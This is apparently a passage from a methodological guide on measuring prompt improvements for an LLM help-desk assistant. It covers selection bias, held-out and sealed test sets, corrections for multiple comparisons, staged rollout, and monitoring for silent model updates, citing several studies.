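Suppose all ten prompts have a true hallucination rate of 20%, and the team tests each one on its own random set of 50 questions. The standard error of each measured rate is $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8/50}$, or 5.7 points. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations better than the mean, so the winner's measured rate will on average be too low by

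$$1.54 \times 5.7 \approx 8.7 \text{ points}.$$

An exact binomial calculation gives 8.3. The team would typically report a rate of about 12% for a prompt whose true rate is 20%, and the other nine prompts would be just as good.

The effect is smaller if all ten prompts answer the same questions. An easy set then flatters every prompt equally, so it can't help one of them win. Only questions on which the prompts get different results can do that. If any two of $K$ equally good prompts differ on a share $d$ of the $n$ questions, the average overstatement is roughly

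$$\kappa_K\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}},$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws (1.03 for four prompts, 1.54 for ten). With ten prompts that differ on 10% of 50 questions, it is 4.9 points, or about two and a half answers. The help desk's examples added only two answers in the bridging runs. If the team picked them as the best of ten sets, luck could explain the whole gain. It is a weaker explanation for the five answers that followed the model update, because nobody chose the update for its score.

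Similar systems are common in practice. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 image classifiers in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. On average, a pair of classifiers was both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. The researchers calculated that this similarity allows about four times as many models to be tested on one set with the same guarantee.

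In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured how much a prompt's score on the questions used to select it overstates its accuracy on new ones. Small Qwen models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions for classifying questions, sorting banking queries or solving school mathematics problems, and kept any rewrite that scored better on a fixed selection set. The final score on that set was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out questions when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256.

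Even when the prompt-rewriting loops started from a good prompt, their reported gains didn't hold on new questions. In four 16-question runs on each of two tasks, the loops reported average gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points, but held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one task and didn't change on the other. Stricter statistical rules for accepting a rewrite didn't improve the final prompts. Scoring the first and current prompts on 64 questions the loop had never used removed the average bias in the estimated gain, but a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points.

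A team can compare its gain with the gain that luck alone would produce. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) estimates that luck would produce a gain of about 3.8 points for the best of nine prompts on 100 validation questions. The actual gain in that run was only 1.3 points, so it was weak evidence of improvement. In another run, with three prompts, the gain was 6.0 points, more than the 3.4 estimated for luck, and the new prompt also did better on a separate test set.

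### An answer key inside the prompt

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, examined copying and luck in the same system. Their agent writes reports with citations from a fixed store of news articles. It has two system prompts, one for an orchestrator that plans and writes the report, and one for a researcher that searches the articles.

The citation reward runs from 0 to 1. It is zero if the report's main answer is wrong. Otherwise it is a weighted average of four checks: whether the cited page exists, is relevant and supports the claim, and whether the citations are numbered properly. The support check measures something close to a hallucination rate for cited claims, but the reward as a whole does not.

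An optimiser called GEPA had GPT-5.5 read the agent's failures on 24 training tasks and rewrite the prompts. It produced six rewrites and chose the one with the best score on 24 validation tasks. The researchers then ran the original and chosen prompts on 500 held-out tasks. No topic appeared in more than one of the three sets.

| | Original prompts | Chosen prompts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 validation tasks | 0.672 | 0.874 | 0.202 |
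| 500 held-out tasks | 0.702 | 0.781 | 0.079 |

The held-out gain has a 95% interval of 0.051 to 0.107, so the improvement is real, but the gain measured on the validation tasks was about 2.6 times as large. The reward rose on 287 held-out tasks, fell on 147 and stayed the same on 66.

Nearly half the words in the chosen prompts were in sections such as "Known Benchmark Facts", which paired training questions with their answers. Those answers should have been of little use on the validation tasks, which had no topics in common with the training tasks. The copied answers may therefore not explain the gap, even though they looked like the obvious cause.

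Lumer and colleagues ran both versions on the 24 training questions to check whether the copied answers helped. The gain was 0.090, close to the held-out gain and less than half the validation gain. Both versions scored 0.92 for correct main answers, so having the answers in the prompt didn't make the agent right more often. On 96 new questions about the training topics, the gain was 0.071 for topics with copied answers and 0.154 for the others, the opposite of what memorisation would produce.

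The 0.090 figure is weak evidence by itself. If scores varied as much between tasks as they did in the held-out set, its 95% interval would be about −0.04 to 0.22, which includes the validation gain of 0.202. The unchanged correctness and the separation of topics are stronger evidence. A more direct test would have been to delete the answer key and rerun the training questions.

Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to choosing a winner on few tasks with a noisy judge, and the numbers are roughly consistent with that. A gain measured on 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.065, so picking the best of six rewrites could inflate the winner's measured gain by as much as about 0.08 on average. The gap was 0.123, and the rest could come from which 24 tasks happened to be in the validation set.

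Two more complete runs of the optimiser with different random seeds support this explanation.

| Run | Validation gain | Held-out gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.202 | 0.079 | 0.123 |
| Second | 0.290 | 0.130 | 0.160 |
| Third | 0.147 | 0.112 | 0.034 |

The held-out gain was clearly above zero in every run and averaged 0.107, so the first result wasn't a fluke. The validation gain poorly predicted the size of the held-out gain. The third run had the smallest validation gain but beat the first run on held-out tasks.

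The researchers also varied the optimiser's feedback, with two runs per setting and 120 held-out tasks. When the feedback listed each check separately, the average held-out gain was 0.075. Coarser scores gave 0.079, and averaging three verdicts gave 0.059, so neither made much difference. When the feedback was a single number, the held-out reward fell by 0.021, which is compatible with no change. Lumer and colleagues call the itemised feedback the causal ingredient. Two runs per setting is weak evidence for that, but the explanation is plausible, since a score of 0.6 alone doesn't show what to fix. A help-desk team should likewise record which claim lacked support, not just that the answer failed.

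The useful rules were simple, such as checking that a page supports the specific claim before citing it. With the answer key deleted, the prompts kept 57% of the gain on 100 held-out tasks, although neither that gain nor the remainder was statistically significant at that sample size. But one new rule, to put the answer first, sometimes made the agent commit to a wrong answer where the original had hedged.

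### Tied at 16 out of 24

A development set can also be too small to distinguish a good prompt from a bad one. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026), three copies of GPT-5.5 with different roles debated whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. An optimiser produced several rewritten versions of their prompts, two of which each got 16 of 24 development examples right, one more than the original.

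| | Development, of 24 | Held-out, of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 15 (62.5%) | 64 (53.3%) |
| Sceptic's prompt rewritten | 16 (66.7%) | 71 (59.2%) |
| Domain expert's prompt rewritten | 16 (66.7%) | 61 (50.8%) |

The tied versions differed by 8.3 points on the held-out examples, and one was worse than the original. This isn't surprising, because the 95% Wilson interval for 16 out of 24 is 47% to 82%.

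The winner's lead over the original is also less certain than it looks. The winner fixed seven examples and broke none, which gives a p-value of 0.016. But Ji compared seven alternatives with the original on those 120 examples, and each extra comparison makes it more likely that one looks good by chance. The Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons, raises this one to about 0.11. Repeated runs of the original prompts also varied by about 3.3 points.

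Ji therefore calls the rewrite promising but exploratory. On a second set of 120 examples, the gain was 5.0 points (p = 0.031). That test covered only one prompt, chosen beforehand, so the result needs no correction for the other six prompts, and a small real gain seems likely. In all seven cases that the new prompt fixed in the first set, the judges had abstained under the original prompt, so the new prompt mainly made them more willing to commit to an answer.

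### Prompts that fail on unfamiliar questions

Even a held-out set overstates the gain if customers start asking different kinds of questions. *TextReg* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts that automatic optimisers had tuned on easy puzzles, such as working out the order of three objects, on harder versions with five or seven objects. It did the same with different sets of arithmetic problems, and compared the tuned prompts with a plain prompt that only asked for step-by-step reasoning.

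Across four small models and six test sets, the prompts from TextGrad, a widely used optimiser, scored below the plain prompt in 14 of 24 cases and above it in seven. Some differences were tiny, but on five-object ordering puzzles, Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy fell from 57.0% with the plain prompt to 46.1% with the optimised ones. On puzzles about tracking seven shuffled objects, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 48.5% to 66.7%. The prompts had been tuned on another model, Qwen2.5 7B, so these results combine the effects of new questions and a new model.

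Fu and colleagues blame narrow rules that pile up as an optimiser patches one failure after another. Their example of a narrow rule is to count tomatoes as vegetables, while a broad rule would be to list every item before counting. Their method, which discards corrections that apply only to the examples at hand, beat TextGrad in nearly all of the 24 cases. A help-desk team can apply the same test by hand, for example by asking how a proposed instruction that mentions the refund page would affect a question about storage.

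A long, specific prompt can fit its training questions too closely and do worse on new questions of the same kind. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) used Gemini 2.0 Flash to detect hate speech. A long prompt optimised for accuracy had an error rate of 8.7% on training examples but 14.1% on test examples, about the same as a simple handwritten question (14.5%). An optimiser that also favoured natural wording chose "Is this hate speech?", which had a higher training error (13.1%) but a lower test error (11.2%).

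### Three sets of questions

The remedy is to use one set of questions for writing prompts, another for choosing among them, and a third for the final test. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) notes that this is necessary even when the model never learns from the questions, because choosing a prompt by its score is enough to bias that score.

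| Set | What the team sees | Purpose | Possible size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Questions, answers and every failure | Writing and debugging prompts | The existing 50 |
| Selection | Total scores only | Choosing one candidate | 200 |
| Sealed test | Pass or fail | Deciding whether to release it | 500 |

All questions that depend on the same help page should go into the same set, following Lumer and colleagues' separation of topics. Somebody who doesn't write prompts should hold the sealed set. The team should open it only when it has one candidate prompt, a written prediction and a planned release, perhaps once a quarter.

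If the team can't collect that many questions, it can randomly split the ones it has in half, choose the best prompt on one half, score it on the other, and average the results over many splits. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) used this method to check whether an optimiser had discarded a better prompt than the one it returned. A discarded prompt appeared to be better by 0.021 when it was chosen and scored on the same test data, but over 200 random splits the average difference was −0.001. Splitting corrects for choosing among finished prompts, but not for answers that someone copied into them.

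### How often to open the sealed set

Ten independent comparisons at the 5% level have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction and the less strict Holm correction both reduce this risk. Holm multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first result that isn't significant. A team that tests only one candidate on the sealed set doesn't need to correct for the candidates it rejected earlier on other questions.

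Opening the same sealed set again creates a further problem. The team now knows whether the last candidate passed, and its next candidate depends on that. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, deal with this by returning only the decision and making the test stricter each time. For one candidate per opening, their rule sets the p-value needed at opening $t$, after $p$ earlier passes, at

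$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\binom{t-1}{p}}.$$

The binomial term counts the possible sequences of passes and failures so far. With $\alpha$ = 0.05, the chance of ever approving a version that isn't better than its predecessor is at most 5%, however many times the team uses the set.

| Opening | Earlier passes | One-sided p-value needed | Recoveries needed if nothing regresses |
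|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.0125 | 7 |
| Second | 0 | 0.0042 | 8 |
| Second | 1 | 0.0014 | 10 |
| Third | 2 | 0.0003 | 12 |

Version B's 11 recoveries and two regressions give a one-sided p-value of 0.011. On a sealed set, the same result would pass the first time the set was opened but not the second.

Sun and colleagues tested the rule on a program that repeatedly adjusted a classifier of forest types, using 2,000 evaluation examples for up to 200 rounds. Keeping the best candidate each time led to 75 false promotions in 30 runs, about a fifth of all promotions. Their rule led to none and achieved about the same final improvement. A plain Bonferroni correction also led to none, but it rejected so many good changes that the total gain was 2.35 points instead of 7.02. The rule's practical advantage over Bonferroni in this test was greater statistical power, since Bonferroni's weakness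 when evaluation examples are reused didn't show up.

Ordinary reuse of test questions may do less harm than the theory allows. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites a review of more than a hundred machine-learning competitions that found little overfitting to reused test sets. One explanation is that developers react only to clear improvements on the previous best score, so they learn little about the hidden questions. This protection weakens when a test returns scores on many criteria. In deliberate attacks on four language-model benchmarks, the attacker's entry ranked first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 48.5% of trials when the test returned a single score, and in 95.2% when it returned feedback on separate tasks.

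Those attacks used thousands of submissions, far more than a help desk would make, but they are still a reason to leave breakdowns by question type or severity out of routine sealed-set results. The team can get detailed feedback from the development set. If it needs the full breakdown of a sealed test, for example after an unexpected failure, it should move those questions to the development set and draw new ones for the sealed set.

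The team should also replace a sealed question if its answer appears in a prompt, if someone has read the assistant's response to it, or if the help page has changed. Running the current version on both the old and new sets shows how much of any change in score comes from the questions. An entirely new set starts a new error budget.

### Releasing the version in stages

A staged rollout limits the harm from problems that the tests missed. The team might give version B to 5% of customers, then 25%, then everyone, with a written rule at each stage for when to stop. The team should assign customers to versions at random and keep a small group on version A until the end for comparison.

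The early stages are too small to measure a modest improvement, but they can reveal severe faults. If 300 labelled answers contain no false promise of a refund, the true rate is probably below 1%. Checking the groups every day and stopping at the first significant difference would reintroduce the multiple comparisons problem. The team should therefore fix the number of checks in advance.

After the rollout, reviewers should keep labelling a random sample of live answers. Complaints are a poor substitute, because many customers won't realise that an answer was false. If the normal rate is 6% and reviewers label 200 answers a week, they would expect about 12 hallucinations, and an alarm set at 23 would rarely go off by chance. If the rate doubled to 12%, the alarm would go off in about 63% of weeks. Smaller rises take longer to detect, so the team should also look at the total over several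 weeks.

There is little settled advice on how to check whether a gain holds. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, quotes practitioners' repeated requests for guidance on monitoring methods.

### When the provider changes the model again

Pinning the model version prevents most unplanned changes, but not all. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that a hosted model's behaviour changed between June and August under the same pinned version. The model refused two questions it had previously answered, although one of the other measures did not change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that a dated version of GPT-4o produced a strong effect across eight runs in May and no effect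 across eight runs of the same test in June. The researchers infer that the provider updated the model without announcing it, though a change in the provider's surrounding software might also explain the difference.

Automatic checks can detect such changes cheaply. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) sent tiny requests every hour to 189 hosted models for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the first word or piece of a word in each reply. It detected 37 likely changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which users might expect to be stable. The estimated cost was 14 cents per model per year. The method shows only that something changed, so an alarm should trigger a rerun of the evaluation set. Commey also suggests asking a few canary questions, whose answers reveal a characteristic behaviour of the model.

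An announced upgrade needs the same test, even if the new model is better on average. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studied five updates within model families and one upgrade from Llama 2 to Llama 3 on six benchmarks. Even when an update raised average accuracy, the new model could get questions wrong that the old one had answered correctly. No single measure, such as the new model's confidence, reliably predicted which questions these would be. Providers' release notes rarely disclose regressions, according to Chishti and colleagues.

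The prompt also affects how many regressions a model update causes. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) replaced older models with newer ones in a system that judges search results, leaving the prompts unchanged. For nearly all model families, a detailed rubric-based prompt led to far more regressions than a simpler one.

After an update, the help-desk team should therefore rerun the current prompt, the current prompt without its examples, and version A's prompt, because a shorter prompt may now do just as well. Someone should also check the prompt for outdated facts, such as the old 30-day return period, because an answer that repeats one will still count as correct if the evaluation set contains the same error.
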